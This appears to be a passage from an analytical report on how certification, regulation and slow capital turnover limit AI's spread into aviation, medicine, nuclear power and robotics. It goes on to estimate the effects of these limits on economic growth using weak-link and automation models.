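Updates also require suitable hardware. An update can enable a car to drive itself if the car has enough cameras and processing power and a computer can control its brakes, steering and accelerator. A 1990s airliner has an autopilot, but someone would have to install a camera before software could use one to find the runway.

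### Retrofit kits

A kit can supply the missing hardware. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is adding automatic controls to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that carries freight on short routes. Cessna has built more than 3,000 of them. The system is meant to handle everything from taxiing to landing while a pilot on the ground supervises. In November 2023 a Caravan flew for about 12 minutes with nobody aboard.

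Reliable Robotics still needs a supplemental type certificate, which is FAA approval for modifying an existing design. In 2023 the FAA accepted the company's certification plan, which relied on existing rules rather than exemptions. But the company was still working towards approval at the end of 2025, two years after the flight. Garmin's Autoland, which owners can also retrofit, is a much narrower system.

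A company also has to repeat part of the work for every type of aircraft. If approval for one type costs $50 million (an invented figure), that is about $17,000 per aircraft for a fleet of 3,000 and $500,000 for a fleet of 100. Rare aircraft may therefore never get a kit, even if the technology would work on them.

Retrofits spread more easily on private land, where fewer rules apply. In January 2025 John Deere presented cameras and computers that let a tractor work a field with nobody in the cab, and said owners could add them to some existing tractors. Most American states require no approval for this, but California's workplace safety rules have long required a driver at the controls of a moving farm machine.

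### Robots at human controls

A robot that works the same levers and switches as a person could, in principle, operate almost any machine without altering it. The US Air Force tested this idea with ROBOpilot, built by DZYNE Technologies. Engineers replaced the pilot's seat in a 1968 Cessna 206, a small propeller aircraft, with a frame holding motors, cameras and mechanical arms. The robot worked the control yoke, pedals and throttle, and read the dials. The engineers could then remove it and return the aircraft to a human pilot.

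ROBOpilot first flew in August 2019, for two hours over a test range in Utah. It was damaged in a landing accident the same month. After an investigation, the Air Force installed the robot in another Cessna 206 and flew it for 2.2 hours in September 2020. The flights proved that the method works. But they took place over an empty test range, where the worst likely outcome was the loss of an old Cessna, and they didn't come close to proving that the method is safe enough for passengers.

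Putting a robot in the pilot's seat and leaving the aircraft unchanged would not help much with a civil regulator. The robot changes the assumptions behind an airliner's certification as much as new flight software would, and it can fail in new ways, such as by jamming an arm against the controls. Operating rules also require licensed pilots in an airliner and licensed operators in a nuclear control room, and no robot can get either licence.

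Humanoid robots could eventually make this approach widely usable, because one design could work in many places built for people. They are still rare. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, while factories install more than 500,000 conventional industrial robots a year. The best-documented humanoids do simple, repetitive work. Robots made by Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Agility's Digit had moved 100,000 plastic containers in a Georgia warehouse by late 2025.

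AI's ability to control robots is improving faster than those jobs suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests. On RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls two simulated arms, Hinchcliffe reports a score of 64.9% for Anthropic and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, simulated grippers don't wear out or get greasy as real ones do, and a robot that succeeds two times in three would be useless in a control room.

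Certification matters less for humanoids in factories and warehouses, where American employers can usually install a robot without a regulator's prior approval. Employers are still responsible for their workers' safety, which is harder to ensure around a humanoid than around an ordinary robot. An industrial arm can cut its power in an emergency, but a walking robot that does so falls over, possibly onto someone. In 2025 an international committee was still writing a safety standard for robots that have to balance.

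Slow capital turnover is also a problem with humanoids. Owners can keep their old machines, but they have to buy robots to run them, and manufacturers have to build those robots first. If production doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, manufacturers would not have built ten million in total until 2034. Faster growth is possible, but it would need factories, motors and batteries that do not exist yet.

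### What remains out of reach

| Route | Avoids certification? | Avoids replacing equipment? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for desk work | Yes | Yes | Physical work, and tasks that require a licensed person |
| Advice in regulated industries | Mostly | Yes | A human has to check each decision |
| Updates over the air | Sometimes, as with American cars | Yes, if the hardware is suitable | Machines without the right sensors and computer controls |
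| Retrofit kits | Rarely, except on private land | Yes | The cost of approval for each type of machine |
| Robots at human controls | Not where the law requires a human operator | Yes, but somebody must build the robots | Reliability and the supply of robots |

None of these routes lets AI fly passengers, diagnose a scan or run a reactor by itself before a regulator approves it. Physical work outside the regulated industries, such as cleaning, building and cooking, is also mostly out of reach for now, but that is due to a lack of cheap, capable robots and has little to do with slow approval.

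## Can certification be made faster, by AI or by governments?

Regulators must approve AI before it can fly passengers or diagnose scans by itself, so how soon it does those jobs depends partly on how much the certification lag can be shortened. The lag has four parts, and AI could shorten some far more than others.

| Part of the lag | What takes the time | How much AI could help |
|---|---|---|
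| Paperwork | Writing plans, safety arguments and answers to the regulator's questions | A great deal |
| Engineering evidence | Checking code, running simulations and testing hardware | A great deal for code, much less for physical tests |
| Real-world evidence | Trials, supervised use and accident records | Only where failures are common or simulations are trustworthy |
| Waiting for the regulator | Queues, reviews, hearings and the writing of new rules | Some, mainly in the review itself |

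In an invented example, certifying a system takes 12 months of paperwork, 36 months of gathering engineering evidence, 24 months of gathering real-world evidence and 12 months of waiting, one after another, for a total of 84 months, or seven years. If AI cut the paperwork and the waiting to a tenth of their length, the total would fall to about 62 months. Halving the time for engineering evidence too would bring it down to about 44 months, more than half of it spent on real-world evidence. To cut certification from years to months, a company would need a faster way to learn how its system behaves in use.

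### Drafting and reading the documents

In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that compiles the engineering and safety reports for a nuclear licence application from existing data. People check the reports, and the tool does not do the safety analysis itself.

In the nuclear upgrades, drafting software might have caught the mistake that forced Constellation to replace its whole Limerick application, but it would not have finished the design that Duke was missing at Oconee. Easier drafting could even slow a review if applicants respond by sending regulators more to read.

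Regulators have started to use AI too. The FDA gave its staff a language-model assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. One official said that an earlier trial had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. A few weeks later, CNN reported employees' complaints that Elsa had invented studies. Reviewers who have to check every citation save much less time, though newer models make fewer such mistakes.

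Governments can also speed up certification by hiring more reviewers. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. About 3% of new drugs were later taken off the market for safety reasons, both before and after the change, so part of the earlier wait was time spent in a queue for review.

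### Letting an uncertified tool write aircraft software

Aviation rules already allow AI to write flight software. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, a developer has to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it does its job reliably. A developer could therefore use a frontier model to write Level A code, the most critical kind, without qualifying the model, as long as the code goes through every required review and test.

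Using AI to write critical software brings limited savings, because checking the software usually costs more than writing it. AI can also draft the tests, but people still have to review them. To replace the reviewers with AI, the developer has to qualify the AI as a tool, which raises the same problem as certifying a neural network for the cockpit.

An AI system can write a mathematical proof that code is correct, and a small conventional program can check each step. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, so the developer has to qualify only the checker, not the AI. A supplement to DO-178C has let proofs replace some tests since 2011, and Airbus had already done this for software on its A380.

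### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification on every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows only that it works on one input. Until recently, verification was too expensive for most software. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a million lines of flight software would take about 2,300 person-years.

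In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs. The tests can try only some inputs, whereas a typical proof shows that no input up to a set size can crash the test program with a memory error. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix them before it could finish the proof.

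*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times as many as for seL4. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but a computer checks them, so nobody has to.

The new library proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, however. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification says, while the library proofs only rule out certain kinds of crash. An image library that passed could still produce the wrong output, such as pictures that are upside down.

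A smaller project came closer to proving full correctness. Theorem had AI translate 1,276 statements from a textbook between two proof languages and prove that each translation was faithful. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI did 97% of them unaided. Staff solved six very hard statements in about two person-days, and the AI then finished the rest. By Theorem's estimate, people would have needed 2.5 person-years for the verification alone. Nobody had to write a separate specification, because the original text defined what a correct translation was. An owner replacing one digital control system with another might be able to use the old program as the specification, but analogue circuits have no program to compare with.

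For most software, somebody has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. A proof also relies on the assumption that whatever lies underneath the program works correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

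MCAS, the software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shows why the specification matters. It worked as Boeing had designed it to, so a proof that the code met its requirements would probably have succeeded. The mistakes were in the requirements and in Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

Nobody can write a full specification for recognising a runway in a photograph, so proofs are more useful for the simple checking program that designers can pair with a neural network. Proofs could also replace much manual checking like that done on Darlington's software. For conventional safety software, a year of checking could plausibly shrink to weeks.

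Physical tests will not speed up as much. The newest 737, the MAX 10, needed nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026). AI might design a better set of flights and spot problems in the data sooner, but someone still has to fly the plane. Some nuclear tests take even longer, because engineers have to leave fuel samples in a reactor for years to see how the fuel ages.

### How much experience a safety claim needs

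The 3/n rule for medical tests and robotaxi miles follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at random, on average λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn).

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some value, a company needs enough hours that a system with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them all without failing. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. Zero failures in n hours therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about

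3/n per hour.

The limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is one per billion hours, so a company would need three billion hours without one to show that it meets the limit. If the world's airlines flew 25,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours each a year, the whole fleet would take 40 years to fly that many hours.

Cars crash more often, so they need fewer test miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match American human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

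These figures assume that the software stays the same. A company that replaces its AI model every few months has to argue that the miles driven by the old model are evidence about the new one.

Aircraft makers don't collect three billion hours of real-world evidence for ordinary systems, because regulators accept calculations and careful development instead. A learned system needs so much evidence because engineers don't yet have an accepted way to show that the system is safe by those means.

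### Simulation, large fleets and monitoring

A simulator can run millions of hours of driving a day, but most of it is as uneventful as real driving. In 2023 researchers led by the University of Michigan published a way to concentrate on the dangerous moments. They trained the simulated cars around the one being tested to make risky manoeuvres, such as cutting in, when these were most likely to cause a crash. Because they knew how much more often these manoeuvres happened than in normal driving, they could correct for the difference and estimate the normal crash rate. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

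A 1,000-fold gain would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000. However, the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how other drivers behave. A simulator also won't show how a car handles a kind of roadworks that its makers never thought of, and Waymo's trouble on Californian freeways began with a closed construction site. Simulation can replace a lot of driving in familiar conditions, but a company still needs real miles to discover what its simulator left out.

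A large fleet can drive those miles quickly. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in California alone in about two years. But a company usually gets a fleet that large only after approval, so regulators have to let the fleet grow in stages.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a theoretical case for limiting how quickly use of a new technology can grow. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator about the technology and may care less about the harm the technology does. The regulator can learn by letting use expand, which risks harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping the growth rate and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. They assume that nobody can reverse an expansion, which is too pessimistic for software that a company can switch off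 overnight. They also point out that some side effects become visible only with time, however many machines are in use. For example, flying more aircraft for a month would not show whether pilots lose their skills over ten years.

How large each stage of deployment can be depends on how much harm a failure would do. After n hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to 3/n, so the next n hours could bring about three failures. A regulator might accept that risk for delivery robots but never for airliners.

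Monitoring also works only if somebody acts on it. After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

### Emergency authorisation

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best evidence that approval can be very fast. During a declared emergency, American law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved medical product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. Pfizer and BioNTech asked for authorisation of their vaccine on 20 November 2020 and got it three weeks later, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years.

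The companies still ran the trial, giving the vaccine to about 22,000 people and a placebo to as many others. They saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trial also finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. Showing that the vaccine was 95% effective took only 170 infections, which occurred in less than four months.

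By the 3/n rule, a trial of that size could rule out only side effects more common than about one in 7,000. Monitoring after authorisation of a different vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, found six cases of a rare type of blood clot in nearly seven million doses, a risk too small for any practical trial to have detected. American authorities paused use of the vaccine in April 2021.

The FDA also relaxed its rules too far in one case. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, and many inaccurate tests reached the market. It reversed the policy in May, and two of its officials later wrote that the policy had been flawed.

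At least one AI product benefited from the FDA's emergency powers. In June 2020 the agency authorised software from CLEW Medical that predicts which intensive-care patients are likely to deteriorate, and about eight months later it cleared the software through the normal 510(k) route. But these powers depend on an emergency such as a pandemic or a chemical attack, so they can't speed up medical AI in ordinary times. The FDA could still overlap trial stages and keep in close contact with companies before they apply.

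### The rewriting of American nuclear rules

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Murphy (2026) reports in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that such approvals had previously taken several years.

The NRC has since made decisions much faster. In September 2026 it let the Tennessee Valley Authority build a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, as Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports. In November it approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant that the chemical company Dow may build in Texas. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the NRC kept to its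 18-month schedule even though it had never approved a reactor with this type of core.

Both projects had a head start. The Clinch River site already had an early permit from 2019, and Canada had licensed the construction of the same reactor design at Darlington. The Long Mott reactors will use a type of coated fuel covered by a US Energy Department testing programme that began in 2002, so a short review can rely on evidence that took decades to collect.

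An owner with a construction permit still needs a separate operating licence to run the plant. Dow hasn't yet decided whether to build Long Mott. If it does, Dow says the plant could start up early next decade, which would be several years after the construction permit.

Small test reactors have moved faster. The Energy Department can authorise these without the NRC, and four of them achieved a sustained chain reaction by 4 July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that Aalo Atomics reached this point less than eight months after breaking ground. Aalo ran its reactor at zero power, which tests the physics of the core but not how the plant behaves when it is hot. Experts quoted in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) think such reactors could still be years away from supplying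 much electricity.

The NRC finalised several rule changes in the autumn of 2026:

- Commercial applicants can reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised and tested. They must explain any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- Hearings on objections to a licence, which often took years, should take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases. They will run alongside the technical review instead of following it (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
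- The NRC's independent committee of safety experts will concentrate on new technologies and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). A protection system that used AI would presumably still count as new.

The largest changes are in a single 553-page proposed rule that is not yet final (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The rule would also apply to existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), so it matters for retrofits. The order asked for final rules by November 2026, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the work would continue well into 2027.

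The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that the president's orders for faster approvals had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring the agency to submit its rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this and said that the agency would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. No commercial reactor approved on the new timetable has operated yet, so there is no safety record to judge it by.

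### Competition between jurisdictions

A government that approves a technology early may attract the companies that make it. In October 2023, China's aviation regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, a pilotless electric aircraft that carries two passengers, less than three years after accepting the application. The approval shows that a regulator can quickly certify a pilotless passenger aircraft that is small and flies short, fixed routes. It does not let EHang fly passengers in Europe or the United States.

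American states compete in the same way. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no errors, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.2%. That may be good enough for a renewal that a pharmacist also sees, but the standard for aircraft is far stricter.

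In *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. Each government fears falling behind the other, which makes the idea more plausible than it would be in calmer times. Even in the scenario, people and robots have to make, move and assemble the machines.

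A zone with lighter rules would help most with factories, since a robot that builds other robots never has to leave. It would help much less with aircraft and medical devices, because their makers need customers in places with other regulators. A country can also revoke a zone's rules. Companies went to Próspera, a zone in Honduras, partly to offer experimental medical treatments. The Honduran congress repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024.

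### How an accident can slow approval down

The aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes shows how quickly a regulator can become stricter. Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A law passed in December 2020 tightened control over those employees and required companies to disclose more about systems like MCAS and the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots react.

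The effect is visible in the time between each model's first flight and its certificate.

| Model | First flight | FAA certificate | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years and 5 months |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years and 4 months |

AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) gives the certification date for the MAX 7, and Haynes's *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (2026) gives the date for the MAX 10. The first MAX 10 will not reach an airline until 2027, according to Werner's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (2026).

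All three are versions of one aircraft, so harder engineering is unlikely to explain all the extra years. It explains some of them, because Boeing had to fix a problem with the engines' anti-icing system that could have damaged the engines. Boeing also added a better system for measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow, the measurement that had wrongly triggered MCAS. Closer scrutiny probably accounts for much of the rest, and the panel blowout on a MAX 9 in January 2024 increased that scrutiny again.

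Other regulators became less trusting too. Before the crashes, they had largely accepted the FAA's judgement, which saved manufacturers from repeating the whole certification process in each country. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

AI could provoke a similar reaction, as robotaxi failures already have in California and China. A government that speeds up approval by accepting weaker evidence raises the chance of an accident that slows approval for everyone, including companies with better products.

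### Which lags could fall from years to months

The estimates below are judgements. They assume that AI keeps improving, that regulators use it, and that no major accident intervenes.

| Approval | Recent or expected time | Plausible time by the early 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk uses of general medical AI | 2 to 6 years, mostly waiting for guidance | 6 to 18 months |
| Digital safety controls in an existing reactor | 39 months at Limerick | 12 to 18 months |
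| Construction permit for a new reactor | 14 to 18 months, down from several years | 9 to 15 months |
| New type of airliner | 5 to 9 years | 4 to 7 years |
| One pilot alone during an airliner's cruise | No agreed route to approval | 5 years or more after a maker presents a complete system |

Medical software has the best prospects for faster certification. Much of its delay comes from waiting for rules, and UpDoc's clearance shows that the review itself can be quick. Mistakes in medicine are common enough for a trial of a few thousand patients to measure them, and a company can withdraw a faulty model at once. In October 2026, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, 2026). Uses where a rare mistake could kill would take longer to certify because they need much larger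 trials.

Easier proofs and faster paperwork could save a year or two in certifying an airliner, but flight tests would still be needed and failures would still have to be extremely rare. Approval for flying with one pilot would be even harder to speed up, since EASA wants years of data from new cockpits with two pilots before it considers removing one.

The nuclear estimate is the easiest to test. The NRC says that its Limerick decision prepares the way for similar upgrades across the country, and the next plant owner to apply can reuse much of the argument. If a second plant applies to install nearly the same system and still waits three years, then neither paperwork nor novelty was the main cause of the delay, and faster AI would do little to shorten it.

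## How much would the brakes slow economic growth?

Even with AI's help, approving a new type of airliner will probably take four to seven years in the early 2030s. A delay like that slows the whole economy more when other industries need the new machine to keep growing. A software company can double its output without new aircraft, but a hospital whose AI reads every scan instantly still can't operate on more patients than its surgeons have time for.

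Surgery is a weak link in this example, meaning a task that limits total output because improvement elsewhere cannot make up for it.

### How tightly a weak link limits output

The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily an economy substitutes one task for another when prices change. Suppose the price of legal advice falls by 10% relative to surgery. If σ is 0.5, people buy only about 5% more legal advice relative to surgery, so legal advice's share of spending falls. Whenever σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that have not improved.

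Take an economy with σ = 0.5, in which tasks that cannot improve account for 5% of spending. Call them slow tasks and the rest fast tasks, and measure everything so that it starts at 1. Economists' usual production function then becomes

1/total output = 0.05/slow output + 0.95/fast output.

If AI makes the fast tasks free, their output can grow without limit and the last term shrinks to zero. Total output rises to 20 times its starting level and stops there. For any slow share s, and any σ below 1, output can rise by a factor of at most

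s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

With s at 5%, that is 20 times for σ = 0.5 but only about 2.7 times for σ = 0.25.

This limit holds only if slow output does not grow. But 95% of workers and machines started out in the fast tasks, which no longer need them. If they could all move to the slow tasks and be just as productive there, slow output would rise 20-fold, and so would the limit on total output.

| Elasticity, σ | Limit if nobody moves | Limit if everybody moves |
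|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 54 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.6 | 89 times | 1,800 times |

The middle column is the better guide for the first few years, because lawyers take years to retrain as nurses and office blocks can't be converted into runways. Over decades, the right-hand column becomes more accurate as workers and capital move between sectors, which certification doesn't prevent. Certification stops an airline from replacing a pilot with AI, but the airline can still train more pilots and buy more of the aircraft that regulators have already approved. The brakes therefore limit how productive flying can become much more than they limit the amount of flying.

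Nobody knows σ precisely, but its value matters a great deal because there would be no limit if it were 1 or more. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes 0.3. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, assumes 0.5 and cites estimates both above and below 1.

### What software alone could add

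Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to work that AI could do without a new machine. If AI did half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with their elasticity of 0.3 and by half with an elasticity of 0.5. If the displaced workers all found equally productive work in the other two thirds of the economy, the gains would be about 80% with the lower elasticity and 125% with the higher one. This report earlier estimated that software alone could eventually reach roughly a third of the economy.

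Korinek and colleagues model the path to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. By 2030, AI makes GDP 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

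The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so even the extreme scenario needs no AI-driven aircraft or robot surgeons. In theory, then, an economy could reach double-digit growth with both brakes fully on, but it could not sustain that growth for long. Growth of 15% a year raises output by half in three years, which is the most the formula allows for σ = 0.5 if nobody moves. If everybody moved, the same growth could last about six years. After that, growth would depend on using AI in physical work, and certification and capital turnover would matter much more than they do now.

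### Jones and Tonetti's long-run model

AI will also improve the tasks that are slow today, so the weak links change over time. Jones and Tonetti model this process, starting from how automation has worked since 1950. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The firm gains nothing at first because the costs are equal, but it gains later as machines keep improving faster than people.

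They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. In the computer industry the gap was at least 9.5 points. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost 87% of its subsequent growth in total factor productivity, the growth not explained by more workers and capital.

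The weakest step is measuring how many tasks firms automated. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In their simulations of the future, better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for the research that produces still better machines. Growth speeds up, but how quickly depends on which history AI repeats:

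- If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but the timing is still useful. Even in the extreme case, income becomes infinite only when the last human tasks disappear. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. With private-business rates of improvement, nobody could use growth figures to tell these futures apart for about 75 years.

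The preliminary draft models neither brake explicitly. It includes no regulator, and a technical improvement reaches every machine at once, old or new. Past delays affect the results only indirectly, as part of the history that sets the pace. The fast simulation takes its pace from computers, which need little approval and wear out quickly, and applies it to aircraft and power stations. The slow simulation is therefore the better guide for industries where both brakes apply.

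### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without a growth model in "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They present slow change as the median outcome, not a certainty.

They expect AI in other industries to go through a feedback loop like the one that slowed driverless cars, in which experience with one version of a product shapes the next. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI can't learn it by reading. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to go through the loop separately, and privacy rules limit how much firms can learn from one another.

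They also make a version of the weak-link argument. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Automating all of today's jobs would therefore not automate the whole economy, because there would be new jobs by then.

Regulation could also spread to uses of AI that it does not now cover. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. A serious accident with AI in law or accounting could similarly lead regulators to require certification for work that software can now do without it.

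In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also criticise people who treat bottlenecks as the end of the discussion. If slow clinical trials would hold back drugs discovered by AI, for example, the next question is how to speed up testing. On this view, the length of a certification lag is partly a choice, and a forecast that treats it as fixed could be too slow.

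### Replies to the slow-diffusion case

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes much of the economic argument. It accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects mainly to the comparison with electricity, noting that smartphones, search engines and social media took off within years, and that a survey of how often adults use AI misses automated use by businesses.

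The smartphone comparison supports fast uptake of AI, but not fast growth. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and billions of people changed their habits within a decade. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, reports that output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 but has grown by only 1.6% a year since.

A better reply is that AI can do some of the adapting. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the underlying point that earlier tools helped people think, while AI does some of the thinking. How much time this saves depends on how much of a reorganisation is design work rather than getting people to agree to it.

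The argument about diffusion has also become more central to debates about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who are relaxed about the danger expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She proposes a test that avoids vague definitions. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical fields such as batteries and robotics in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? Someone who thinks experiments, factories and approvals set the pace will give a low number.

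### Why economists and AI developers disagree about 10% growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They say that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that automation will be fast across the whole economy and that people will keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

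Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in the same period grows by 16.6% a year.

Under the weak-link formula, the growth AI can produce depends heavily on σ. Suppose that AI makes everything free except tasks that account for 10% of spending, which stay as they are. If σ is 0.5, output can rise tenfold, which is 16.6% growth a year for 15 years. If σ is 0.25, output can only slightly more than double, which is about 5% a year over the same period. Two people could therefore agree about what AI can do and which tasks the brakes hold back, but still disagree about growth as much as Amodei and the two economists do, because they assume different values of σ.

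### How fast machines could build more machines

Forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that AI and robots will eventually do all the work, so that human labor no longer limits growth. The limit is then how quickly the economy's machines can produce more machines.

A series of essays published in 2026 estimates how fast the economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The calculation also includes how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. It assumes that computing power and robots, whose bodies cost $30,000 each, replace workers, then finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if owners reinvested everything. A robot working nearly around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so its body would pay for itself in about six weeks.

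With today's production methods, output in such an economy doubles in about 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week factories run. This estimate already allows for declining ore grades and some construction time. If people consumed a plausible share of output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take between one and just over two years. Shifting the United States economy to this mix would take several years, because it now produces too many services and too little machinery.

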